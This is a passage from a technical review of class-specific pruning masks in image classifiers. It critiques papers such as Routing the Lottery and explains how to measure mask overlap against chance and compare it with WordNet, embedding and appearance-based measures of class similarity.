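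Low precision also complicates the comparison with the single network. That network's scores are what we would expect from an ordinary ten-way classifier that is right 48% of the time. Such a classifier gives each picture one label, so it assigns about 10% of pictures to each class, while the subnetworks from *Routing the Lottery* accept about 31%. Balanced accuracy gives the 1,000 cats as much weight as the 9,000 other pictures, which favours a classifier that accepts more. If the single network accepted every picture whose "cat" score passed a lower threshold, its recall would rise, and its balanced accuracy might too, without retraining. So some of the gap between 0.781 and 0.711 may come from how readily each network accepts a picture. Stefański and colleagues suggest that a stricter threshold could restore the subnetworks' precision, but it would also lower their recall.

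The separate networks are a fairer comparison because they are also yes/no classifiers trained on balanced batches. *Routing the Lottery* beats them by about 0.07 in balanced accuracy at 25% and 50% sparsity, but by only 0.012 at 75%. That is good evidence that training shared weights helps, at least in a small network at low sparsity.

### Choosing the mask with the answer in hand

*Routing the Lottery* requires the user to supply the label or context, because it has no component that examines a picture and picks a mask. This is reasonable in some applications. Stefański and colleagues also trained three subnetworks to remove background noise from speech, one each for indoor, outdoor and transport noise. A phone may well be able to detect that it is on a train, and so which subnetwork to use. At 25% sparsity, these subnetworks improved the signal by 7.25 decibels, compared with 6.89 for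 a single pruned network.

With one mask per class, though, choosing the right mask requires already knowing the picture's class. The obvious solution is to run all ten subnetworks and take the highest score. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) similarly merges modules that each output a score for one class into a single network, so that their scores can be compared. For the CIFAR-10 subnetworks in *Routing the Lottery*, the average rates imply that about three of the ten would give a positive result for a typical picture. We would need to know how often the correct subnetwork had the highest score.

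The researchers chose the groups in advance, as Sayyed and Restuccia did, so the network didn't have to learn which pictures belong together.

### How many weights the masks share

The last column of the table suggests that the masks overlap much more than the word "specialized" implies. At 75% sparsity, one CIFAR-10 mask keeps about 31,000 weights and all ten together keep 38,000, so any two masks must share at least 24,000. Ten random masks of the same size would together cover about 119,000. This is hard to reconcile with the low mask similarity that Stefański and colleagues describe at most of these sparsity levels, so the counts may leave something out. The CIFAR-100 counts also look wrong, because they list 944,000 weights for the separate networks, but eight networks of that size would have about 755,000.

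A rough calculation suggests that the masks overlap so much partly because the weights change little before pruning. Training for each class uses 10,000 pictures per pass, half of them from other classes, so ten passes in batches of 320 make about 310 updates. At the paper's learning rate of 0.0001, the Adam optimiser typically moves a weight by no more than about 0.0001 per update, or 0.03 in total. In a layer whose units each have 80 inputs, the initialisation method cited in the paper gives weights a typical size of 0.16. Most weights that start large would therefore still be large when pruning begins, whatever the class. Masks made this way would overlap heavily even for unrelated classes, so only differences in overlap between pairs of classes could be evidence of shared meaning.

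### Tying channels to classes

*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) builds class-specific parts into a network more directly, by giving each channel in the last convolutional layer a gate for every class. For CIFAR-10, the network trains normally for two passes out of three. In the third, the gates for the correct class weaken or switch off the channels that don't belong to it. The gates train along with the weights, and a penalty on their total size pushes each channel to serve only one class or a few.

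During the gated passes, the network could predict the label from which channels are on, without using the picture. The normal passes guard against this because all the channels are on, so they don't reveal the label. The network also runs without gates at test time.

The method had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a gated ResNet20 reached 91.9%, compared with 91.7% for an ordinary one. On ImageNet, a gated ResNet18 reached 67.8%, about two points below the ordinary network. When Liang and colleagues removed the channels whose gates tied them to planes, the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise planes after they removed the tenth of its channels that were most active on them.

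Across 20 trained networks, each class tended to have about six of the 64 channels to itself, with about four shared. When the researchers fixed this pattern by hand and trained new networks with it, the weights of channels for different classes were about half as correlated as in an ordinary network. The researchers chose the overlap in these new networks, so cats share exactly four channels with dogs and exactly four with trucks.

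### Penalising overlap

In *Modularizing while Training*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) include mask overlap in the training loss. They attach a small layer to each convolutional layer to select which channels to use for each picture. One loss term makes the masks of pictures from the same class more similar, and another makes the masks of pictures from different classes less similar. After training, each class's module keeps the channels selected for enough of that class's pictures.

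Modules made this way kept 14.6% of the channels, compared with 56.8% for an earlier method that splits a network after ordinary training. They also lost less accuracy, 1.1 points instead of 2.9. This is useful for engineers who want to reuse part of a network. But the small overlap is not a discovery about neural networks, because the loss penalizes overlap. The penalty applies equally to cats and dogs and to cats and trucks. If the cat and dog modules still overlapped more than the cat and truck modules, that would be more interesting, because training discouraged that overlap.

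### Subnetworks that stay uncertain outside their classes

Caso, Fonio and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle*, address the problem of subnetworks that give the same answer to every picture. They train each subnetwork to recognise one or more chosen classes. For a picture of any other class, the target is an equal probability for every class, which is the most uncertain answer possible. With ten classes, a cat subnetwork should assign 100% to "cat" for a picture of a cat, and 10% to each class for a picture of a truck. The researchers then apply iterative magnitude pruning, using a loss based on these targets in place of the usual one.

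The subnetworks are easier to combine if each one is uncertain about pictures outside its class. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, the cat subnetwork gives "cat" a raw score of 6 and every other class 0, while the truck subnetwork is uncertain and gives every class 0. The average is 3 for "cat" and 0 for the rest, so the combined network is right. If the cat subnetwork gave "cat" a 6 on every picture, a photo of a truck would produce a tie, because the truck subnetwork would give "truck" a 6 and both classes would average 3.

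Caso and colleagues tried both averaging the scores in this way and adding the subnetworks' weights. Adding the weights worked for simple datasets such as MNIST, but averaging the scores worked best for complex ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they added the ten subnetworks one at a time and measured the loss at points between each subnetwork and the sum. The loss stayed close to what they expected from the separate subnetworks for most of the sequence, with mild interference towards the end. The combined networks often performed as well as one trained normally on all the classes.

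The paper begins with the claim that neural networks implicitly learn class-specific modules, and the question of whether researchers can isolate them. In its experiments, each subnetwork trains from its starting weights with a loss designed to make it specialise. The results therefore show that class-specific modules can exist and work together, but not whether researchers can isolate modules that an ordinary network has learned. Testing that would require leaving the network's weights unchanged.

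### Finding structure and creating it

An experiment with arbitrary groupings shows how much training can separate classes. In *Towards Disentangling Information Paths with Coded ResNeXt*, Avranas and Kountouris (2022) used a network in which each block sums the outputs of several parallel branches. Before training, they gave each class a code specifying which branches should respond to it. In their CIFAR-10 network, each class uses all ten branches in the first blocks, five in the middle ones and three in the last. They chose codes that differed as much as possible, without considering what the classes were. During training, a loss term pushes each branch to respond to its assigned classes and not to the others.

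The coded network was more accurate than the ordinary one on all three datasets: 94.4% against 93.7% on CIFAR-10, 78.8% against 76.9% on CIFAR-100, and 80.2% against 79.5% on ImageNet. Removing a class's assigned branches from a block hurt accuracy, and removing the others tended to improve it slightly. Avranas and Kountouris then kept only the branches for one class, about 38% of the CIFAR-10 network's weights, and used what remained as a yes/no classifier. Average precision was 93% and recall was 77%. The same test on an ordinary ResNeXt gave a precision of 13%, barely better than the 10% from accepting every picture.

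So a class-specific subnetwork can work well after joint training even if its place in the network was arbitrary. Its performance doesn't prove that the mask found structure that was already there, or that related classes need to share weights. The ordinary network may still have class-specific parts, but not on the paths the researchers happened to choose.

*Routing the Lottery* needs the same kind of control. On CIFAR-100, its eight meaning-based clusters beat the single network by 0.043 in balanced accuracy at 25% sparsity. Eight random groups of the same sizes might have done as well, but Stefański and colleagues don't report testing them. Shuffling the mask entries within each layer before joint retraining would also show whether the choice of weights matters.

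In a variant of Coded ResNeXt, Avranas and Kountouris kept the loss that silences branches but concatenated the branches' outputs instead of adding them. The precision of the extracted classifiers fell below 20%. The researchers suggest that the next block could detect which branches were silent and use that information. A branch can therefore help the network recognise cats even if it is silent on every picture of a cat, so its activity is not a reliable guide to its function.

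Post-hoc masks are better evidence of what ordinary training does, because the network learned without them. If the cat and dog masks overlap more than the cat and truck masks, and the search didn't cause the difference, the network probably uses more of the same weights for cats and dogs. Jointly trained masks can show that a network can work with separate parts, and how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

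In the main description of *Routing the Lottery*, the masks are complete before joint retraining begins, so retraining cannot change their overlap. The overlap therefore compares ten networks trained separately from the same start. If the cat and dog masks overlap more than other pairs, learning to detect cats and learning to detect dogs leave more of the same weights large. That is a fact about the two tasks, but a network that learns all ten classes at once might divide its weights differently.

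The appendix instead describes pruning and joint retraining as two phases of each round. If the retrained weights carry over into the next round of pruning, chance differences between the early masks could grow. Once the truck mask drops a weight, truck images no longer affect its value, and retraining can fit it to the classes that still use it. The final masks would then partly reflect which weights each class happened to lose first.

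Joint training can still provide evidence about related classes if the researchers don't choose the grouping. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of 512 units into four modules and let only the most active module respond to each picture. One loss term encourages a clear choice for each picture, and another encourages equal use of the modules overall. Neither uses class labels, although the ordinary classification loss still does. On 100 ImageNet classes, classes from the same broad group shared a main module about three times as often as expected by chance. Training created the separation between modules, but no loss term required related classes to share one. The grouping could reflect visual similarity as much as semantic category.

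In the same layer, removing a module cut accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mainly used it and by 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0 points. An ordinary network divided in the same way had a gap of 10.6, so this result is not strong evidence of specialisation. The two networks differed more one layer later, where the gap was 18.2 points in the modular network and 6.8 in the ordinary one. Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with the same two loss terms but all the modules switched on. Its modules also became associated with certain classes, but accuracy fell when only the module associated with a class was left on, because the modules had learned to rely on each other.

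## Measuring how much two masks overlap

Once every class has a mask, we can count how many kept weights any two masks have in common. This count means little on its own, because two masks that each keep three quarters of a network's weights must share at least half of all the weights, even if one mask is for cats and the other for trucks. To interpret an overlap, we need to know how large it would be by chance and how large it would be between two masks for the same class.

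### Two measures of overlap

The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, or intersection over union: the number of weights that both masks keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps. If A and B are the sets of weights that two masks keep, then

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard overlap J is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share no kept weights. Some papers report the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, instead. Weights that both masks remove don't count toward J, which makes a big difference when masks are sparse. Two independent masks that each remove 97% of the weights agree on 94% of their entries, because nearly all the entries are zeros, but their Jaccard overlap is only 0.015.

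Jaccard overlap can be low even when one mask lies entirely inside the other. Suppose the cat mask in the six-weight network keeps weights 1 and 5, and an animal mask keeps weights 1, 2, 5 and 6. They share two of the four weights kept by at least one mask, so J is 0.5. Csordás and colleagues therefore also use intersection over minimum, which divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask. For the cat and animal masks, it is 2/2 = 1.

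Csordás and colleagues' multiplication mask was 3.8 times the size of their addition mask, so the Jaccard index J could not have exceeded 1/3.8 = 0.26, even if the multiplication mask had contained every weight in the addition mask. They note that this size difference partly explains the low overlap they found.

Intersection over minimum has the opposite weakness, because a large mask will contain most of a small one by chance. If one mask keeps 90% of a network's weights, about 90% of the weights in a small, unrelated mask will fall inside it. It is best to report both measures and the mask sizes.

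### Overlap by chance

Suppose two masks each keep a share d of a network's N weights, and each chooses its weights at random, independently of the other. Mask A keeps dN weights. Mask B keeps a share d of those, so the two have d²N weights in common. Adding the sizes of the masks gives 2dN, but this counts the shared weights twice, so the number kept by at least one mask is 2dN − d²N. The chance overlap is therefore

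J₀ = d² / (2d − d²) = d / (2 − d)

If the masks have different densities a and b, the same argument gives ab / (a + b − ab).

| Sparsity | Density d | Chance overlap J₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

An overlap of 0.60 is exactly what chance would give at 25% sparsity, but about four times what it would give at 75%. A corrected score takes this into account:

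(J − J₀) / (1 − J₀)

The score is 0 for masks that overlap as much as random ones, 1 for identical masks, and negative for masks that overlap less than random ones. For an overlap of 0.60, the score is 0 at 25% sparsity, 0.40 at 50%, and 0.53 at 75%.

If all the masks have the same density, J₀ is the same for every pair of classes, so the correction does not change which pairs overlap most. A test of whether classes with similar meanings overlap more within one layer could then omit it. The correction matters when comparing layers, sparsity levels or papers, and when masks differ in size. Stefański and colleagues use the uncorrected formula to compare overlaps between layers and between sparsity levels.

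### Why each layer needs its own correction

Pruning rarely removes the same share of every layer, so pooling the layers can make unrelated masks look related. Suppose every mask for a network keeps 90% of a small layer of 10,000 weights and 10% of a large layer of 90,000 weights. Within each layer, the weights for each mask are selected independently of the other masks.

Each mask keeps 18,000 weights, or 18% of the network, so the formula gives a chance overlap of 0.10. But two masks share 8,100 weights in the small layer and 900 in the large one, so their actual overlap is 9,000/27,000 = 0.33. The corrected score would be 0.26, even though the masks are unrelated. Applying the formula to each layer separately gives a score of 0 in both.

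This may explain a result from Paganini and Forde (2020), *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets*. They pruned identical copies of a network on different image collections. At about 99% sparsity, the masks for a small convolutional network, LeNet, still shared 6–10% of their kept weights, when chance would give about 1%. They concluded that the masks have a core in common. However, they had removed the smallest weights across the whole network, and they note that this rule can leave some layers almost intact. The first layer of this LeNet has only 54 weights, and a mask at 99% sparsity keeps about 480. If every mask kept the whole first layer, that layer alone would make up 11% of each mask.

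Even within a layer, some weights may be useless for every class. In *Signing the Supermask*, Koster, Grothe and Rettinger (2022) trained masks 50 times on handwritten digits, using a network with the same layer sizes as Lenet-300-100. Each run started from new random weights and kept their magnitudes fixed, but the mask could remove a weight or flip its sign. On average, a mask removed 97.2% of the first layer's weights. If the masks had been independent, 24% of those weights (0.972⁵⁰) would have been removed in every run. The actual figure was 54%.

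Pruning removed every weight from 284 of the 784 pixels. Many of these pixels are at the edge of the picture, where digits rarely appear. Masks for separate digits would probably avoid the same pixels, so the masks for 3 and 8 could overlap more than chance even if the network doesn't treat the two digits as related. At this density, leaving out the 284 unused pixels raises the chance overlap from 0.014 to 0.022.

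### Two checks on the published overlaps

Stefański and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 masks in *Routing the Lottery* have a mean overlap of about 0.86 in shallow layers and 0.31 in deep ones. They attribute the high overlap in shallow layers to filters for edges and textures, which are useful for every class.

If the deep layers kept 47% of their weights, independent random masks would have an expected overlap of 0.47 / (2 − 0.47) = 0.31, the same as the observed value. If they kept 20%, the expected overlap would be 0.11, well below the observed 0.31. The paper doesn't give the density of the deep layers or the sparsity level for these overlaps, so we can't tell how 0.31 compares with chance.

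Differences in density could also explain part of the fall in overlap from shallow to deep layers. Units in the deep layers have more inputs, so the network's initialisation method gives them smaller starting weights. A single cut-off for the whole network would therefore remove a larger share of the deep weights. For example, if the weights stayed near their starting values, a cut-off that kept 47% of a layer with 80 inputs per unit would keep about 75% of a layer with 16. The overlap expected by chance would be 0.31 in the 80-input layer and 0.60 in the 16-input layer, even with no difference in how the layers process cats and trucks.

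The second check uses the earlier counts of kept weights from *Routing the Lottery*. It assumes that the count for all ten masks, u, includes every weight kept by at least one of them. Two masks of size m together use at most u weights, so they share at least 2m − u, and their Jaccard overlap is at least (2m − u)/u.

| Sparsity | One mask (m) | Ten masks together (u) | Minimum overlap | Chance overlap | Minimum corrected score |
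|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94,000 | 103,000 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 63,000 | 72,000 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 75% | 31,000 | 38,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

These minimums apply to every pair, including cats and trucks. At 75% sparsity, each weight in use belongs to about eight of the ten masks on average. If the assumption is right, the masks are far more alike than random ones, and related classes have limited room to overlap more than unrelated ones.

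A mean overlap of 0.31 in the deep layers fits these minimums only if those layers contribute few of the kept weights. They would then be very sparse, and 0.31 could be well above chance. Alternatively, the overlaps may come from masks sparser than 75%, or the counts may measure something else. Publishing the masks, or just the density of each layer, would show which explanation is right.

### What a shared start contributes

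Masks pruned from the same initial network can overlap heavily for reasons unrelated to their classes. In an extreme example, Paganini and Forde removed weights at random, using the same random seed for five image datasets. All five masks were identical, giving an overlap of 1, solely because they shared a seed.

Magnitude pruning can have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a layer's starting weights follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.16, and training moves no weight by more than 0.03, the earlier estimate for *Routing the Lottery*. If half the weights are kept, the cut-off is about 0.107. A weight that starts above 0.137 stays above the cut-off for every class, and one that starts below 0.077 stays below it. These two groups make up 39% and 37% of the layer, so the masks can differ only in the remaining 24%. Even if each mask kept a random selection of those borderline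 weights, two masks would overlap by about 0.79, compared with 0.33 for independent masks.

More training can weaken the effect. Paganini and Forde pruned LeNet on five image collections, including handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, starting from the same weights each time. Each mask removed 35.9% of the network. All five masks kept about 15% of the network in common, only slightly more than the 11% expected from independent masks (0.641⁵). Each round of training had about 45,000 updates, compared with an estimated 310 in *Routing the Lottery*, so the weights had much more time to move away from their starting values. The image collections also differ more from one another than the classes of CIFAR-10 do.

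Some of the overlap between any two masks can come from the starting weights and the pruning method. Researchers could measure this amount by making masks for groups of pictures drawn at random from all the classes, because those groups would have no subject in common.

### Repeated runs on the same class

We can't expect a cat mask to overlap more with a dog mask than with a second cat mask, made with the training pictures in a different order or with different random numbers in the search. The overlap between repeated runs is therefore the practical ceiling for comparison. If J_rep is that overlap, we can rescale the score:

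(J − J₀) / (J_rep − J₀)

Suppose each mask keeps half the weights, and the cat and dog masks overlap by 0.65. If masks from repeated runs on the same class overlap by 0.70, the rescaled score is 0.86, so the cat and dog masks are nearly as similar as two masks for the same class. If repeated runs overlap by 0.95, the rescaled score is only 0.51.

Some classes may also have noisier masks than others. If repeated truck masks overlap by only 0.50, they will tend to have low overlap with the masks of every other class, making trucks seem unrelated to the other classes. Measuring the overlap between repeated masks separately for each class would reveal this.

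In a preliminary study, Csordás and colleagues found that their search for masks in a trained network was stable. Masks made by iterative pruning from random weights may be less stable, since Sun and colleagues found this method sensitive to the order of the training data. Stefański and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we don't know whether a difference of a few hundredths in overlap between two pairs of classes is larger than the variation between runs. A full run of their image experiment takes about six hours on one graphics processor, so five repeats would take about 30 hours.

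Repeat runs from new starting weights are harder to use, because the hidden units of different networks don't correspond. Koster and colleagues changed the starting weights and described the masks from different runs as strikingly similar. Their evidence was pictures of pairs of masks and the share of entries that matched. This share was highest in the largest and sparsest layers, mostly because the same entries were zero. They acknowledge that very sparse layers look alike by chance. They found almost no similarity in the first layers of their convolutional networks, where pruning removed fewer weights.

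### Different pruning rules

The choice of pruning rule can affect a mask as much as the images do. Paganini and Forde pruned AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-100 using seven rules and the same random seed. Some rules removed individual weights, chosen by size across the whole network or within each layer. Others removed whole channels, and two removed weights or channels at random.

The two rules that ranked channels by similar measures of size produced the most similar masks. The other masks diverged quickly and had little or no overlap at high sparsity, although several of the pruned networks were similarly accurate. Sparsity alone explains some of this divergence. At 99% sparsity, independent masks have an overlap of 0.005, so a Jaccard distance close to 1 doesn't mean that two masks overlap less than they would by chance. Masks also changed considerably depending on whether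 the remaining weights were reset to their starting values after each round or continued to train.

A cat mask and a dog mask are comparable only if the same procedure produced them. Even then, a pattern of overlap might be specific to the pruning rule. If masks for related classes overlap more than masks for unrelated classes under magnitude pruning, but not under a rule based on the loss, the pattern probably depends on which weights are large, and those are not always the weights needed to recognize the class.

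### A common core and specialists

When two masks overlap partly, the shared weights might detect general features, such as edges, while the others detect features particular to each class. In *Disentangled Lottery Tickets*, Nasif, Jahin and Mridha (2025) propose to test this by splitting a dataset's classes into two halves and pruning a copy of the same starting network on each half. Weights in both masks would form the "core", and weights in only one would be that half's "specialists". Their earlier algorithm kept only the core, which made pruning faster, but they now suspect that the discarded weights held features such as fur and wheels.

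The paper is a research plan with no results yet. It predicts that the core will transfer well to new datasets and that adding the specialists will improve accuracy on the original dataset. For a dataset of 196 kinds of car, it predicts that the specialists for the first 98 kinds will do well on those and little better than guessing on the rest.

Any two masks, even random ones, can be divided into a shared core and "specialists". At 90% sparsity, two independent masks share 1% of the network's weights, and each has another 9% to itself. Two masks made for the same classes, but with the pictures in a different order, would also have a core and "specialists". The planned experiments need this same-class comparison because it shows how many of the unshared weights come from noise.

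Two of the predictions have further problems:

- The core and specialists together have more weights than the core alone, so they may be more accurate for that reason. A fair test would add the same number of randomly chosen weights to the core.
- The plan for the car dataset is to train each specialist subnetwork from its starting weights on all 196 kinds. In the earlier experiments with shuffled masks, some convolutional networks trained about as well with a shuffled mask as with the original. A specialist subnetwork for one half of the cars may therefore simply learn the other half too.

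Some evidence suggests that a core can work by itself. Paganini and Forde took the 15% of LeNet's weights that all five masks had kept, returned them to their starting values and trained them on each collection. The core's accuracy was comparable to that of similarly sparse masks made for a single collection over nine rounds of pruning. Their experiments with larger networks also went well, apart from some failed training runs on pictures of house numbers. The core is therefore a useful subnetwork to start from, but the tests don't show that it detects general features or that the discarded weights are specialised.

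### Different masks for the same computation

A mask is a list of positions, and a network may be able to do the same computation in other positions. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) describes geometrically what a mask encodes. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and a mask restricts the network to the flat slice of this space where all the removed weights are zero. According to the paper, the mask from a successful round of pruning identifies a slice that passes through a region of good solutions. Other slices may pass through good regions too.

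Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied networks simple enough to show what the remaining weights do. The networks learn logical formulas made of clauses, each of which is true if all four of its inputs are on. After training, combining a hidden unit's weights with those of the layer before it reveals recognisable patterns of positive and negative values that count for or against particular clauses.

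One experiment pruned half the weights in a layer, returned the rest to their starting values and retrained the network. Its accuracy was 76.7%, nearly the same as the full network's 77.1%. But only 53% of the full network's patterns reappeared in the same units, and the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of patterns was 0.36. With a random mask of the same size, accuracy was 73.6% and the overlap was 0.12. So the pruned network inherited much of its arrangement from the full one, but patterns could also move to other units with little loss of accuracy.

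Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a winning ticket is a set of places in the network where useful patterns are already close to forming. Several masks can preserve the same set. They studied small networks that compute logical formulas, and they caution that the finding may not extend to larger ones. If it does, a low overlap between the cat and dog masks would not prove that the network recognises cats and dogs in different ways. The problem should be smaller for post-hoc masks, because the weights stay fixed, but a network can still contain two sets of weights that perform the same function.

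### Subnetwork collapse

Stefański and colleagues also use overlap to detect when pruning has gone too far. Up to 70–80% sparsity on CIFAR-10, most subnetworks remained accurate and their masks had what the paper calls low similarity. Beyond that, overlap rose sharply and accuracy fell. The same happened on CIFAR-100 at slightly higher sparsity. They call this subnetwork collapse. They attribute it to heavy pruning forcing the masks onto the same weights, so that the subnetworks are no longer specialised.

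Calculating overlap requires only the masks, so an engineer could use a sudden rise in overlap to decide when to stop pruning, without labelled test images. The rise would be most useful if it came before accuracy dropped. Stefański and colleagues report that it came either before the drop or at the same time.

Chance does not explain the rise, because chance overlap falls as masks become sparser, from 0.14 at 75% sparsity to 0.03 at 95%. But the rise may be a side effect of heavy pruning rather than the cause of the lower accuracy. With a single cut-off for the whole network, the last remaining weights would mostly be in layers that started with large values. The values in these layers are further apart, so a small amount of training rarely changes which ones are largest. All the masks would therefore keep many of the same weights, while other layers would be almost empty and accuracy would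 fall.

The pruning schedule may also make the change look more abrupt. Each step removes 4,096 weights, which is 3% of the network at first, but 13% of the remaining weights at 75% sparsity and 36% at 91%. Frankle and Carbin's method always removes a fifth of the remaining weights. Pruning the single network beyond 75% sparsity in the same steps would be a useful control. That network has only one mask, so if its accuracy fell at the same point, overlap between masks could not be the reason.

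The image-reconstruction experiments in *Routing the Lottery* complicate the explanation further. In each one, a small network learns a single photograph by predicting a pixel's colour from its coordinates. Each kind of region in the photograph, such as trees, has its own mask. Across ten photographs, mask overlap fell towards zero at high sparsity, and reconstruction quality dropped at about the same point. The paper describes these masks as nearly disjoint, but also attributes the drop in quality to subnetworks that "begin to overlap or interfere". Stefański and colleagues also analysed two photographs region by region and report the opposite pattern there, with quality falling as overlap rises.

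One of those two photographs has 15 regions. At 50% sparsity, the regions whose masks overlapped most with the others were reconstructed best. The Spearman correlation between overlap and quality was 0.982, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Stefański and colleagues treat this as further evidence that overlap predicts quality, but the relationship is the reverse of the one in subnetwork collapse, where more overlap goes with worse quality. Both could be true, because regions that are easy to reconstruct might rely mainly on weights that every region needs, while more pruning might still harm all regions by forcing their masks to overlap more.

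Differences in training might explain why overlap rose on CIFAR but fell across the ten photographs. The reconstruction networks trained for 10,000 steps at a learning rate 100 times as high as in the CIFAR experiments, so their weights could move far from their shared starting values and leave the masks nearly independent. The overlap of independent masks approaches zero as they become sparser. Before using overlap as a warning, an engineer would have to find out whether to watch for a rise or a fall with that network and training method.

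## Testing whether overlap follows meaning

To test for semantic alignment, we compare the overlap between two classes' masks with a measure of how close the classes are in meaning. Related classes also tend to look alike, so we need a measure of visual similarity too. Different measures can give quite different results.

### Measures of meaning

WordNet is a database of English in which each noun links upward to broader ones: a dog is a canine, and a canine is a carnivore. Resnik (1999) described counting the links between two nouns as a traditional way to judge their similarity, with fewer links meaning more similar. Path similarity turns the count into a score between 0 and 1:

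path similarity = 1 / (1 + number of links)

The count uses the shortest route, as NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* explains in its documentation for a Python language library. For three pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the routes are:

- Cat and dog meet at "carnivore", through "feline" and "canine". That is 4 links, so the similarity is 1/5 = 0.20.
- Automobile and truck both sit directly under "motor vehicle". That is 2 links, so the similarity is 1/3 = 0.33.
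- Deer and horse meet at "ungulate", the hoofed mammals. The deer gets there through "ruminant" and "even-toed ungulate", and the horse through "equine" and "odd-toed ungulate". That is 6 links, so the similarity is 1/7 = 0.14.

Counting links in the same way for all 45 pairs gives:

| | Airplane | Automobile | Ship | Truck | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
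| Automobile | 8 | | | | | | | | |
| Ship | 5 | 7 | | | | | | | |
| Truck | 8 | 2 | 7 | | | | | | |
| Bird | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13 | | | | | |
| Cat | 18 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 6 | | | | |
| Deer | 19 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 7 | 7 | | | |
| Dog | 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 7 | | |
| Frog | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 | |
| Horse | 19 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Some of these counts are odd. A bird is closer to a frog than a cat is to a dog, because WordNet has many levels between "vertebrate" and each mammal but few between "vertebrate" and birds or frogs. Path similarity therefore tends to be higher between classes that WordNet describes in little detail. A dog is 12 links from a truck but a cat is 17, because "dog" has a second route upward through "domestic animal".

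Two other measures are meant to improve on this. Wu–Palmer similarity is twice the level of the most specific category that two classes share, divided by the sum of the classes' own levels. Counting from the top of WordNet, "carnivore" is at level 12 and cats and dogs are at level 14, so their similarity is 24/28 = 0.86. Birds and frogs also get 0.86, whereas path similarity scores them higher than cats and dogs. Leacock–Chodorow similarity is a logarithm of the path length. It ranks pairs of nouns in the same order as path similarity, so it isn't an independent check on a result that depends only on order.

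*Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) uses path similarity because an earlier comparison found that it agreed best with human judgements. Path similarity requires choosing the right sense of each word. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) had to correct some CIFAR-100 labels by hand in *Semantic Depth Matters*. For example, the default sense of "plate" is home plate in baseball, but the pictures show dishes.

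Text embeddings are an alternative to WordNet. A text encoder turns a class name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Words used in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so two classes can score as similar because they occur together, even if they are not the same kind of thing. CLIP embeddings may also contain information about appearance, since CLIP was trained on images and their captions.

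Dataset superclasses are the simplest measure, because two classes either share one or they don't. In CIFAR-100, 200 of the 4,950 pairs of classes share a superclass. The other 4,750 count as equally unrelated, including buses and streetcars.

### Measures of appearance

We can compare two classes' pictures by, for example, averaging the differences in brightness and colour between their pixels. This makes classes with similar backgrounds and layouts seem more alike, and shifting a picture by one pixel can change the result a lot. We can also run the pictures through a trained network and measure the distance between their internal features. Feature distances are less sensitive to small shifts, but the network was trained to separate the labels, so its features may already reflect meaning.

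The last layer of a classifier also has a list of weights for each class. Filus and Żarski compared classes by the cosine similarity of these lists, which requires no pictures. They also measured how often the classifier mistakes one class for another. This shows directly which classes the network has trouble separating, but an accurate network never confuses most pairs, so those pairs all tie at zero.

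### How well meaning and appearance agree

In *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018), the researchers compared five measures of meaning with five of appearance on CIFAR-100. All the measures of meaning used WordNet. The measures of appearance were two pixel differences, an index of structural similarity, a summary of scene layout called GIST, and the confusions of five ResNet-32 classifiers. The agreement between them, as Spearman correlations, was:

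| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Among the five measures of meaning | 0.89 |
| Among the five measures of appearance | 0.17 |
| Average meaning with average appearance | 0.23 |
| Average meaning with confusions | 0.39 |
| The other four measures of appearance, averaged, with confusions | 0.21 |

These comparisons seem to include each class paired with itself, which raises the correlations slightly. Brust and Denzler found a correlation of 0.17 between appearance and a measure that records only whether two classes are identical. Controlling for that measure lowers the correlation between meaning and appearance from 0.23 to about 0.21, and the correlation between meaning and confusions from 0.39 to about 0.37.

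The agreement is weak partly because the measures of appearance are simple. Brust and Denzler found that appearance and meaning disagreed most when comparing forests with animals that people often photograph in them. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports that distances between classes in a trained ResNet-50's internal features correlate highly with their distances in WordNet. In *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015), however, soccer balls and football helmets were close in a network's outputs but far apart in WordNet. For Egyptian cats, the two measures gave similar lists of nearest classes.

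The choice of similarity measure can reverse a trend. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 networks on images of objects pasted onto backgrounds from photographs of other classes. They first measured the distance between the object's class and the background's original class using the last-layer weights of ten classifiers. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points from the nearest pairs to the furthest. With WordNet distances, accuracy fell and then rose, and with CLIP text embeddings it was higher for the furthest pairs than for the nearest. Mask overlap could also match one similarity measure and not another, so researchers should report which measure they used and why.

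### Ranking the pairs

Spearman correlation compares how two measures rank the pairs and ignores the sizes of the gaps between values. This suits path similarity because turning link counts into fractions stretches some gaps and shrinks others. The MetaCPAN documentation for a Perl version of path similarity warns that this conversion can distort ordinary correlations.

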